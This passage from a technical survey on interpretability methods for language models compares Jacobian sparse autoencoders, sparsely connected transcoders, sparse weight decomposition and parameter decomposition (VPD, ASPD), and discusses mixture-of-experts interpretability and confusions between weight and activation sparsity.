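adjusted weight = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aᵢ]

where E is an average over a large body of text, j is the earlier latent and i the later one. If French text and Python code never occur together, the interference weight between them becomes zero. For a latent that favours names of games, the adjusted list keeps a connection to "ultimate frisbee" and drops many unrelated ones. But the formula also deletes some real connections. If one latent always silences another, the two never fire together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the connection matters.

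Restricting the task works better. Among latents active on two-digit sums, most connections make sense. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into latents that promote numbers ending in 5.

### A penalty on the derivatives

These methods accept the latents as they are and try to find the important connections afterwards. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained the latents to have few strong connections. They trained a pair of TopK SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP block and one on its output y, to minimise

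loss = error in x + error in y + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here the Jacobian entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output latent i with respect to input latent j, k is the number of active latents in each SAE, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is zero, the result is two ordinary SAEs.

Calculating every derivative would be impossibly expensive. With 32,000 latents in each SAE and 1,000 tokens in a batch, there would be about a trillion. But TopK fixes the inactive latents at zero, so only pairs of active latents can have nonzero derivatives. With k = 32, that leaves at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 per token, or about one in a million. For MLP blocks of the kind used in GPT-2, Farnik and colleagues also derived a direct formula:

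J = (E V) diag(f′(z)) (W D)

D holds the decoder columns of the active input latents, and E holds the encoder rows of the active output latents. W and V are the block's weights, z is the list of sums its neurons receive, and f′(z) holds the slopes of the activation function at those sums. The result is a table of virtual weights through the MLP block. These weights can change from token to token because the slopes do. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for interactions between SAE features in small language models, uses the same calculation.

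Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, slightly longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each. In the larger Pythia-410M, a penalty of λ = 0.5 greatly reduced the number of derivatives above 0.01 while preserving the model's predictions almost as well as SAEs trained without it. Larger penalties made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. The latents' description scores were about the same as those of ordinary SAEs.

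The penalty does not make the derivatives between active latents exactly zero, so researchers have to count how many exceed a cut-off. This count can fall even if the connections have not become more selective. For example, if every derivative is 0.02 and the cut-off is 0.01, multiplying them all by 0.4 reduces the count to zero. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing measures that depend on all the derivatives with measures that depend mainly on the largest. The measures that depend on all the derivatives fell much more, so the penalty had mostly weakened the small connections.

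They also compared trained transformers with transformers whose weights they had replaced with random ones. The derivatives were sparser in the trained models, and the penalty had a larger effect in those models. This is encouraging because ordinary SAEs can have similar description scores on trained and random models. But the comparison uses fixed cut-offs, so some of the difference may come from the overall size of the derivatives. A measure that ignores size would make the comparison more convincing.

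A derivative describes only small changes, so the researchers tested larger ones by subtracting 1 from the activations of input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly as much as the derivative predicted. Most of the exceptions were pairs with a derivative near zero in which the output latent switched off completely. A list of large derivatives would miss these connections. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, the relationship was a straight line in 88%, a line with a threshold in 10% and something else in 2%. These tests changed one latent at a time, so they don't show what happens when several change together.

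The strongest connections are generally interpretable, but not always informative. In one example, both connected latents fire just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". Since they have the same meaning, the connection reveals little about what the block computes.

The method also covers only one MLP block at a time, and Farnik and colleagues have not yet adapted it to the gated blocks in most recent models. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) calculates the Jacobian between two SAEs across a whole transformer block, including attention, but keeps the keys and values from earlier positions fixed.

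### A separate limit on connections

A latent in a Jacobian SAE can depend on a few inputs for one token and a different few for the next. Jacob Drori, who later tested the circuits of weight-sparse transformers, tried to make the connections the same for every token. Drori's sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders have a learned mask M, whose entries are all 0 or 1, over the virtual weights:

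a_later = TopK((M ⊙ V) a_earlier)

Olah and colleagues suggest using a similar mask to remove interference weights. A mask entry of 0 removes the connection on every input, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

The K in TopK limits the number of active latents per token, and a penalty on M controls C, the median number of connections per latent. These settings are separate, so a model can have a low K and a high C, or the reverse.

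Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. The first run uses the model's real activations and no mask, while the second calculates later latents from earlier ones through the masked connections. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both runs and differences between the two runs. Without the first run, the transcoders could learn to imitate the model's activations through a different mechanism. The second run takes attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, so it doesn't explain which positions the attention heads attend to.

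Drori tested the method on the six-layer Pythia-70M. Reconstruction error fell as C rose but levelled off while still high, because errors from early layers accumulate even when no connections are missing. With C at about 100, many latents and connections were understandable. One latent fired on capitalised words after "of" and had 169 connections, while another had no discernible meaning. Drori doubted that these results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, but did not make the comparison. Clear benefits might require fewer than 20 connections per latent.

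Many latents also died during training. Each dictionary started with eight times as many latents as the model has channels, so if seven in eight die, only as many remain as there are channels. Nearly as many died in ordinary transcoders and SAEs trained for comparison, so the mask was probably not the main cause. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether sparse connections work. Applying the method to larger models would also take much more memory, because the mask has an entry for every pair of latents in every pair of dictionaries.

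Feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones, is a more fundamental difficulty because it increases the number of connections. Suppose a later latent should fire whenever the text mentions an animal. If the earlier dictionary has an "animal" latent, one connection is enough. If it instead has 200 latents for specific animals, such as elephants and lizards, the later latent needs 200 connections. A sentence about an elephant activates one earlier latent with either dictionary, so the activations are equally sparse.

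The two goals can conflict. Describing an elephant takes two active latents if one represents "animal" and the other represents what is particular to elephants, but only one if a single latent represents "elephant". A strict limit on active latents therefore favours the dictionary with the single "elephant" latent, even though it needs more connections. Having both an "animal" latent and a complete "elephant" latent doesn't solve the problem, because the reconstruction would include the animal part twice when both are active.

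Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", but no latent was active on all of them, and latents became more specific as the transcoder grew. They group related latents by hand, which reduces the number of nodes in the graph but takes a lot of work and probably discards information.

### When few dependencies reveal the hidden factors

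Sparse connections are also worth looking for on theoretical grounds, because they can sometimes determine which features are the right ones. Hillar and Sommer's theorem identifies features by assuming that few are active at once. Theorems on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) instead assume that each observed variable depends on only a few features.

ICA is a method for recovering hidden factors s, which are assumed to vary independently, from observations x = f(s). If f can be any nonlinear function, this is impossible without further assumptions. Two independent factors with bell-curve distributions, for example, can be rotated into two mixtures that are also independent and have the same distributions. For factors with other distributions, one can first stretch each into a bell curve, then rotate them and undo the stretching.

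Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, proved that sparse dependence can rule out such mixtures. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so there are as many observations as factors.
- The derivatives vary enough between inputs to reveal the full pattern of dependencies.
- The learned model has no more nonzero entries in its Jacobian than the true one.
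- For every factor, there is a set of observations that all depend on it and have no other factor in common.

Any model that fits the data under these conditions recovers the true factors, except for their order and an invertible rescaling of each.

Suppose x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃. Only s₁ affects both x₁ and x₃, only s₂ affects both x₁ and x₂, and only s₃ affects both x₂ and x₃, so the fourth assumption holds. The Jacobian has six nonzero entries. If a model rotates s₁ and s₂ by 45 degrees, x₂ and x₃ each depend on three factors instead of two, which brings the total to at least seven. The third assumption rules this model out. But if s₁ and s₂ always affected the same observations, rotating them would not add entries, and sparsity could not separate them.

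The fourth assumption has to hold for every factor, so a single exception removes the guarantee for all of them. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) relaxes this and other conditions. It allows more observed variables than factors, which makes the fourth assumption easier to satisfy. A photograph may have millions of pixels but only dozens of hidden factors. The paper also allows some factors to be dependent or to lack sparse connections, as long as those factors change with another variable, such as a class label, that takes enough different values.

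Other work weakens the assumptions further. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) cites a proof that uses sparse Jacobians and does not assume independent factors. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) proves that a learner favouring sparse Jacobians can recover which factors affect which observations, even if the true dependencies are not sparse.

These theorems support the idea behind Jacobian SAEs, but they don't guarantee that the method finds a model's true features. In the theorem of Zheng and colleagues, a dependency counts if it is nonzero for at least one input, which is closer to Drori's fixed connections than to the Jacobian SAE penalty on the size of the derivatives at each token. Both their theorem and Zheng and Zhang's extension also require at least as many observed variables as factors, whereas SAEs usually have many more latents than the model has channels.

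## Sparse parts found in the weights of a dense model

Researchers can look for simple parts in the weights of a trained model instead of learning sparsely connected features from its activations. Pruning is the crudest way to do this, and it did not shrink the circuits of image models, perhaps because it deletes weights but keeps the original units. Newer methods introduce new units by writing a weight matrix either as a product of two sparse matrices or as a sum of components, few of which matter on any one input.

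### One matrix as a product of two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with two sparse matrices A and B:

hW ≈ hAB

Here h is a row of input numbers, so it comes before the matrix. Between A and B lies a new set of middle units. Column i of A holds the weights with which unit i reads the inputs, and row i of B holds the weights with which it writes to the outputs. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) chooses A and B to minimise

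average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with L0(A) + L0(B) ≤ K

where the average covers sample inputs and K is the number of nonzero weights allowed.

Suppose that W has these 16 weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −0.1 |
| Input 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Input 4 | 0.1 | −2 | −1 | −4 |

Two middle units with 10 weights in total nearly reproduce W. Unit 1 reads inputs 1 and 2 with weights 1 and 2, and writes to outputs 1, 2 and 3 with weights 2, 1 and 3. Unit 2 reads inputs 3 and 4 with weights 1 and −1, and writes to outputs 2, 3 and 4 with weights 2, 1 and 4. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), their activations are 3 and 1, so the output is 3 × (2, 1, 3, 0) + (0, 2, 1, 4) = (6, 5, 10, 4). W gives (6.1, 5, 10, 4). Pruning W itself to 10 weights would delete the four small weights and two of the larger ones.

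Finding the best A and B is too hard for large matrices. Yan and colleagues use a method from model compression that holds one matrix fixed, improves the other, keeps its largest entries and then swaps their roles. Using sample inputs shifts the errors towards directions that the model rarely uses. SWD can also work without data by minimising ‖W − AB‖². With a quarter as many nonzero weights as W, the data-free version was closer to W than the version that used sample inputs (a relative error of 0.37 instead of 0.42), but the model's predictions were worse.

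### Fewer edges than a transcoder

To compare SWD with transcoders, Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix in each of five language models. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the matrix connects the 3,072 neurons of an MLP block to 768 residual channels. They aimed to compare only replacements whose next-token losses were within 0.001 of each other, though one of the transcoders for the largest model slightly missed this target. The SWD versions in this table have half as many nonzero weights as W:

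| Model | Tokens used to fit SWD | Tokens used to train the transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | 2.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 25.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 25.2–33.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 25.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | 67.1–134.2 million |

The researchers then looked for circuits that perform tasks such as choosing the right pronoun. They ranked each method's units by their estimated contribution to the correct answer, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their averages. An edge is a nonzero reading or writing weight of a unit in the circuit. SWD's circuits needed fewer edges on all four tasks in GPT-2, and the trend was the same in the Qwen models.

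In a repeat of the GPT-2 test that used zeros instead of averages, SWD needed 12,303 edges to keep the full score on a number-comparison task, while a transcoder with 3,072 latents needed 184,320. This 15-fold difference overstates SWD's advantage because the two were not equally faithful to the model. The SWD version tested was a sparser one, with a quarter as many nonzero weights as W, and it raised the model's loss by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder.

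The difference is also smaller when counted in units rather than edges. Each transcoder latent has 3,840 edges, because it reads all 3,072 neurons and writes to all 768 channels, so the transcoder's circuit had 48 latents. An average unit in the sparser SWD version has 768 edges, so its circuit probably had about 16 units. SWD therefore used roughly a third as many units, each with a fifth as many edges on average.

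Yan and colleagues also tested whether other factorisations work as well as SWD. They wrote the same GPT-2 matrix as a product of two dense matrices, once with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method, and once with random axes. Both versions reproduced the model almost perfectly but needed more edges than SWD. This is partly because each dense unit has 3,840 edges, compared with an average of 1,536 for SWD with half the weights. When the team counted units instead, SWD still did better in most cases, but the dense versions were competitive on one task and on parts of another.

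SWD's advantage was less clear when the transcoder replaced a whole MLP block, as transcoders usually do. With SWD, ablating fewer edges often caused the same damage, but the transcoder was competitive on several other measures.

The team also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, and further training of the nonzero weights lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion, but the SWD count excludes OpenAI's original training of GPT-2. The model trained from scratch was also only partway through its planned training, and about a third of its weights were still nonzero, far more than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest transformers.

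### Middle units with hundreds of connections

Even in the sparser SWD version of the GPT-2 matrix, an average unit reads from about 576 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to about 192 of the 768 channels. Many of those neurons are probably polysemantic, so listing all of a unit's inputs would not explain when it fires. Gao and colleagues' models have far fewer connections per unit because they learn their neurons and connections together.

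There is little evidence that the middle units are meaningful. Yan and colleagues examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and a language model described each one from the passages that activated it most strongly. Four descriptions involved numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task, and the other two involved punctuation and species names. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of the passages describe lobsters, so a unit that seems to respond to species names may have a broader role.

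A more basic objection is that many different pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same W. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units may change with the sample data, the starting point and the number of weights allowed. Finding a small circuit with SWD therefore doesn't show that the model's computation naturally divides into those units.

### Components used on only some inputs

Parameter decomposition tries to find that natural division by identifying which components of the weights the model needs on each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD writes a network's weights as a sum of components. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then trains the top few to reproduce the network's output by themselves. It also penalises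 complicated components.

Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components of a 67-million-parameter model would take 67 billion numbers. A successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), made the method cheaper by dividing each matrix separately:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Component c reads the input with the weights in the vector v_c and writes to the output with the weights in the vector u_c, and Δ is a small remainder. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so each component can in principle correspond to one of many features in superposition.

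SPD and its successor, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also train a second network to predict the importance g_c of each component at each token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). To test these predictions, the program multiplies each component by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be any number from 0 to 1. An essential component always stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can have any strength. If the predictions are right, the model's output should hardly change whatever the values of r_c. A separate penalty keeps the importance values low, so that few components count as necessary.

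### Random and adversarial ablation

Switching off all the seemingly unnecessary components at once is not enough to show that they are unnecessary, because their effects can cancel. If one component raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output.

Partial ablation also helps prevent feature splitting. Suppose a decomposition contains ten near-copies of one component and marks a different copy as essential on each input. The output is correct when the other nine are switched off, but when they are left on at an average strength of 0.5, their combined effect with the essential copy is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as strong as it should be, so training discourages this solution.

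SPD chooses r_c at random, which can miss serious failures. For example, 100 supposedly unnecessary components might include 50 that each raise an output by 0.1 and 50 that each lower it by 0.1. Random strengths would typically change the output by only about 0.3, but fully keeping the first 50 and removing the rest would change it by 5. VPD, introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging values of r_c.

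But this test can be too strict, as the same example shows. If the 100 small effects are interference between features in superposition, the model works because they normally cancel, and a reader may reasonably want to ignore them. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same strengths for every text in a batch, so it can't adapt to the interference in each text. They say they don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

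### What VPD found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 components that mattered on at least some text. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at each token.

| Components left on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components | 2.72 |
| Necessary components, and the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
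| Necessary components only | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the 205 components omit a good deal of what it learned. The adversarial results are more worrying. An optimiser searched for harmful ablations, but could change only components that were supposed to be at least partly unnecessary. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones.

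VPD seems to avoid feature splitting. When it was allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger transcoders used nearly all their extra latents. VPD also predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on similar objectives.

VPD also works on attention. Many of the model's heads attend to the previous token, and researchers would normally study each head separately. VPD found one query component that contributes to this behaviour in several heads, and removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

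The clearest demonstration of adversarial ablation uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. The researchers searched for a small set of components that could make this prediction with all the others switched off, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", while others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 90%.

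Adversarially ablating the other components reduces the probability to less than 0.05%, so the six components are not a complete explanation. When the team required the circuit to withstand such ablations, it grew to 150 components, and the probability under attack was 44%. The six components are enough to produce the word, but the model also needs others to suppress competing predictions. Some of Drori's pruned circuits were misleading in the same way. A circuit that does much better than its model, as the six-component one does, should arouse suspicion.

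### Dense components with sparse use

VPD fits neither activation sparsity nor weight sparsity. Its components consist of weights, but nothing in its training pushes their individual entries to zero. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has MLP matrices of the same size as the GPT-2 matrix in the SWD experiments, so the methods are easy to compare:

| Method | Units that matter or are active at one token | Weights in each unit |
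|---|---|---|
| SWD with half the weights | nearly all 768 | about 1,536 |
| Transcoder | few | 3,840 |
| VPD | few | 3,840 |

In this table, VPD resembles a transcoder more than SWD does. But a transcoder latent is inactive when its own activation is zero, while a VPD component can interact strongly with the input and still count as unnecessary if later layers cancel its effect. VPD is therefore sparse in the components that affect the output, and these change from token to token. The 205 necessary components are spread over 24 matrices, an average of about nine per matrix. Adding nine components gives a matrix whose rank is at most nine instead of 768, though nearly all its entries are nonzero.

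The connections between components are not sparse either. Bushnaq and colleagues draw them as graphs, using gradients as edge strengths that apply to only one prompt. The researchers say that such graphs show where information flows but not what each component calculates.

### Doubts about larger models

Finding the components also takes a lot of computation. Judging by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it analyses. This network does not have to be interpretable, because ablation can test its predictions, but the computation it requires matters for larger models. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the original model.

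Even so, a post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Two other teams got poor results with it on other models. On the GPT-2 matrix that Yan and colleagues studied, VPD with its original objective did not match the other methods' fidelity even after 1.6 billion tokens.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested it on one matrix in each of three models. A language model was shown five texts, four where one component was active and one where a different component was active, and was asked to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2.

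| Model | VPD | Transcoder variant | Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

In the two larger models, VPD's components could be told apart no better than by chance, and ignoring weak importance values did not help. Removing components chosen for their effect on a particular SAE feature was also no more precise than removing random ones. These experiments decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole model and tuned the method for it, so better tuning might improve the results.

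Some evidence suggests that VPD's components allow precise edits in the small model. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one component so that the model completed most emoticons as surprised faces, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results when fine-tuning changed only a component whose description mentioned German and nothing else.

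Cao and colleagues argue that weights alone do not determine the right components, and that VPD learns too little about each matrix from changes in the model's final output. Their alternative, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), switches each component on and off with a latent from a sparse autoencoder that it trains at the same time. It also requires the active components to reproduce the matrix's own output:

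ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here g_c is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise. Removing ASPD components from Qwen3-8B was 6.7 times as precise as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for VPD components. In GPT-2, removing two components from an attention head strongly suppressed a pattern that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name.

These results support using activations to find parts of the weights, but ASPD drops VPD's distinctive requirements that components add up to W and withstand arbitrary ablations of the inactive ones. When Cao and colleagues added both requirements to the transcoder variant, most of its scores got worse. ASPD's components are therefore easier to read in large models, but some could be convenient descriptions of a matrix's output that do not correspond to separate mechanisms in the model.

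## Errors that come from treating the two as one

"Sparse" can describe a model's weights or its activations, and readers who don't check which one a result concerns can easily misunderstand it. For example, they may infer sparse connections from sparse features, read meaning into neurons that ordinary training has made inactive, or assume that a model with fewer weights also has fewer neurons.

### Expecting readable circuits from mixture-of-experts models

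Engineers often call mixture-of-experts models sparse. Each layer of such a model has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, in place of the usual one. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts, runs the top few and combines their outputs:

y = Σ gⱼ Eⱼ(x)

Here Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and gⱼ is the share the router gives it, which is zero for experts that do not run. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

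Mixture-of-experts models have sparse activations, because each token uses only some blocks of neurons, but their weights are not sparse. Suppose a layer's 8,192 neurons are divided into 128 experts of 64 neurons each, and each token is routed to eight experts. A token then uses only 512 neurons, but if the model has 256 channels, each neuron still has 512 nonzero weights, one from and one to each channel. Gao and colleagues therefore call these models "weight-dense". Anyone tracing a circuit through an expert will find as many connections per neuron as in an ordinary model.

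Experts might still be easier to interpret because their neurons only have to handle the tokens the router sends them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that very small networks trained on artificial data had less superposition with experts than without. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX code, from only a few neurons. Single-neuron classifiers did much better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, especially when the router chose a small share of the experts.

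However, the comparison favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so there are 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model of the same depth has 48 MLP blocks. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it. If nine in ten of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Some of the neurons' apparent clarity may therefore be due to the router.

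Researchers also disagree about whether a whole expert has one describable role. Herbst and colleagues say that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. Most of their one-sentence descriptions of experts had F1 scores above 0.8, but half of the test examples were positive, so always answering yes would have scored 0.67.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used a stricter test, in which only 15% of the examples were positive and always answering yes scored 0.26. Descriptions made with Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. Lasy and colleagues think one-sentence descriptions fail because an expert usually has several unrelated roles. They sorted SAE features into about 50 groups by meaning and, for each expert, picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it.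 An expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with 1 for a perfectly specialised expert and 16.6 for a random selection. One expert handled both C/C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

Topics that rarely occur together can sensibly share an expert because they seldom interfere with each other. Training also usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly, which can split one topic across many experts. When Lasy and colleagues wrote descriptions that covered an expert's separate roles, the scores rose to 0.49 and 0.60. The figure of 11 groups may overstate how mixed the experts are, though, since an expert devoted to programming could easily have features in several groups.

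Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more order in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained SAEs with about a million latents on the outputs of three layers. A layer's output is a sum over experts, so the activation of any active latent i is too, apart from a constant:

activation of latent i = Σ gⱼ (eᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

where eᵢ is the latent's encoder row. Each term shows how much one expert contributed. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a latent supplied 51% of the positive total on average, although the router's largest share averaged only 23%. Between 85% and 93% of latents in the three layers had just one or two main contributors.

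Zhuo and colleagues examined the latents that each expert mainly drives. For one expert, 87% of these latents concerned Java, compared with 2% in a sample from the other experts. Another expert specialised in geometry. But expert 72 covered both algorithms and physical fitness. The team also calculated such percentages for only four experts.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues studied what the expert adds to the output. The models also differ, with 32 experts per layer in gpt-oss-20b, 64 in OLMoE and 128 in Qwen3, and each expert can have a narrower role when there are more of them. The evidence suggests that many experts have recognisable roles, often more than one. But labelling an expert "Java" does not explain how its densely connected neurons produce its output.

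### Treating a silent unit as a deleted one

If neuron i is silent on some input, its column of V might as well consist of zeros for that input. Yin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DuoGPT*, therefore describe activation sparsity as "dynamic structured weight sparsity", and *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) uses a similar phrase. Let m(x) be a list with a 1 for every neuron that is active on input x and a 0 for every other neuron. Then

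V(m(x) ⊙ h) = (V diag(m(x))) h

The matrix in brackets on the right is V with the silent neurons' columns set to zero. Its zeros depend on the input x, whereas a pruned matrix has the same zeros for every input.

One error is to assume that a neuron can be safely deleted because it is inactive on a sample of inputs. Activation sparsity is dynamic, meaning that which neurons are active depends on the input. If a neuron fires only on French text, deleting it changes nothing on a thousand English prompts but makes the model worse at French.

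Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Activation-Weight Sparsity*, measured how much this matters in Llama 3 8B. They compared which activations were large enough to keep on different pieces of text, dividing the number kept on both by the number kept on either. The result was usually between 0.20 and 0.35. Two random selections that each kept half of the activations would score 0.33, so what the model needs on one text says little about what it needs on another. The team then ran its method, which also prunes some weights, with a fixed selection of activations instead of a new one for each input:

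| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5% | 6.1 |
| 50% sparsity, new selection for each input | 68.2% | 6.6 |
| 50% sparsity, fixed selection | 52.4% | 55.3 |

Some cases fall between activation sparsity and weight sparsity because several inputs have to share one selection of activations. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in one matrix of Llama 2 7B, a method could drop about 60% of the activations for a single input but only 38% for four inputs at once, with the same error. As the number of inputs grows, the method turns into ordinary pruning.

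In the OPT family of language models, the early layers have the sparsest activations, but *Polar Sparsity* (2025) found that nearly all the neurons in those layers fired at least once across 10,000 samples. Only a dead unit, one that is silent on every input, is safe to delete, so activation sparsity alone saves no storage. As Yin and colleagues point out, the full dense model has to stay in memory because nobody knows in advance which weights the next input will need.

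### Confusing two L1 penalties

An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, but they can be the absolute values of weights or of activations:

loss = error + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|

loss = error + λ × average over inputs of Σ |hᵢ|

Some pruning methods use the first formula. Many SAEs use the second, as does *ProSparse* (2024), a method for making language models' activations sparser. "L1 regularisation" can describe either formula, but the two penalties can favour different solutions even in a network with two units.

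Suppose that channel a is 1 when a text is computer code, and channel b is 1 when the code is Python. The possible inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two ReLU units have to reproduce both channels. They can have one unit for code and one for Python, or one unit for Python code and one for all other code:

| | Code and Python | Python code and other code |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 reads with, writes with | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 1) |
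| Unit 2 reads with, writes with | (0, 1), (0, 1) | (1, −1), (1, 0) |
| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 6 |
| Activations on other code | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Activations on Python code | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Average sum of activations, if half the code is Python | 1.5 | 1 |

Both solutions are exact. The first has 4 nonzero weights and the second has 6, so a penalty on weights favours the first. A penalty on activations favours the second, which never has more than one active unit. No unit in the second solution fires on all code, which makes it a case of absorption. In this example, the activation penalty would therefore encourage absorption, while the weight penalty would discourage it.

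The penalty on activations depends on the data. If only a tenth of the code is Python, the averages for code become 1.1 and 1, while the sums of weights stay at 4 and 6.

A penalty on activations can also be reduced without making them sparser. Halving every reading weight and doubling every writing weight halves the activations and leaves the output unchanged. In the first solution, the average would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, while the sum of the weights would rise from 4 to 5. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of each writing column at 1, and the penalty is still lower for the second solution under that constraint.

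### Applying results about activations to pruning

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, begin by noting that pruning can shrink networks by more than 90% with little loss of accuracy. They ask whether interpretable features survive such extreme sparsification, and conclude that interpretability collapses. But they tested this by reducing the number of active latents in an SAE, without pruning any weights. They say this gives direct control over the capacity for features, and they list several kinds of pruning as untested. Their title and conclusion are much broader than the experiment.

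The SAE used 8,192 latents to represent activations inside an image autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The images came from two computer-generated collections, dSprites (simple shapes that vary in five ways) and Shapes3D (coloured scenes that vary in six). The cap on active latents fell from 500 to 50 over 50 passes through the training data. Roy and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than 1 in 1,000 test images.

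| | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents with a cap of 500 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Dead latents with a cap of 50 | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Dead latents with an L1 penalty on activations instead | 41.7% | 90.6% |

These results show that very sparse activations can leave much of an SAE unused. Another 100 passes through the data revived almost none of the dead latents, and halving the threshold for counting a latent as dead hardly changed the rates. Different training might have helped, as it did in OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs.

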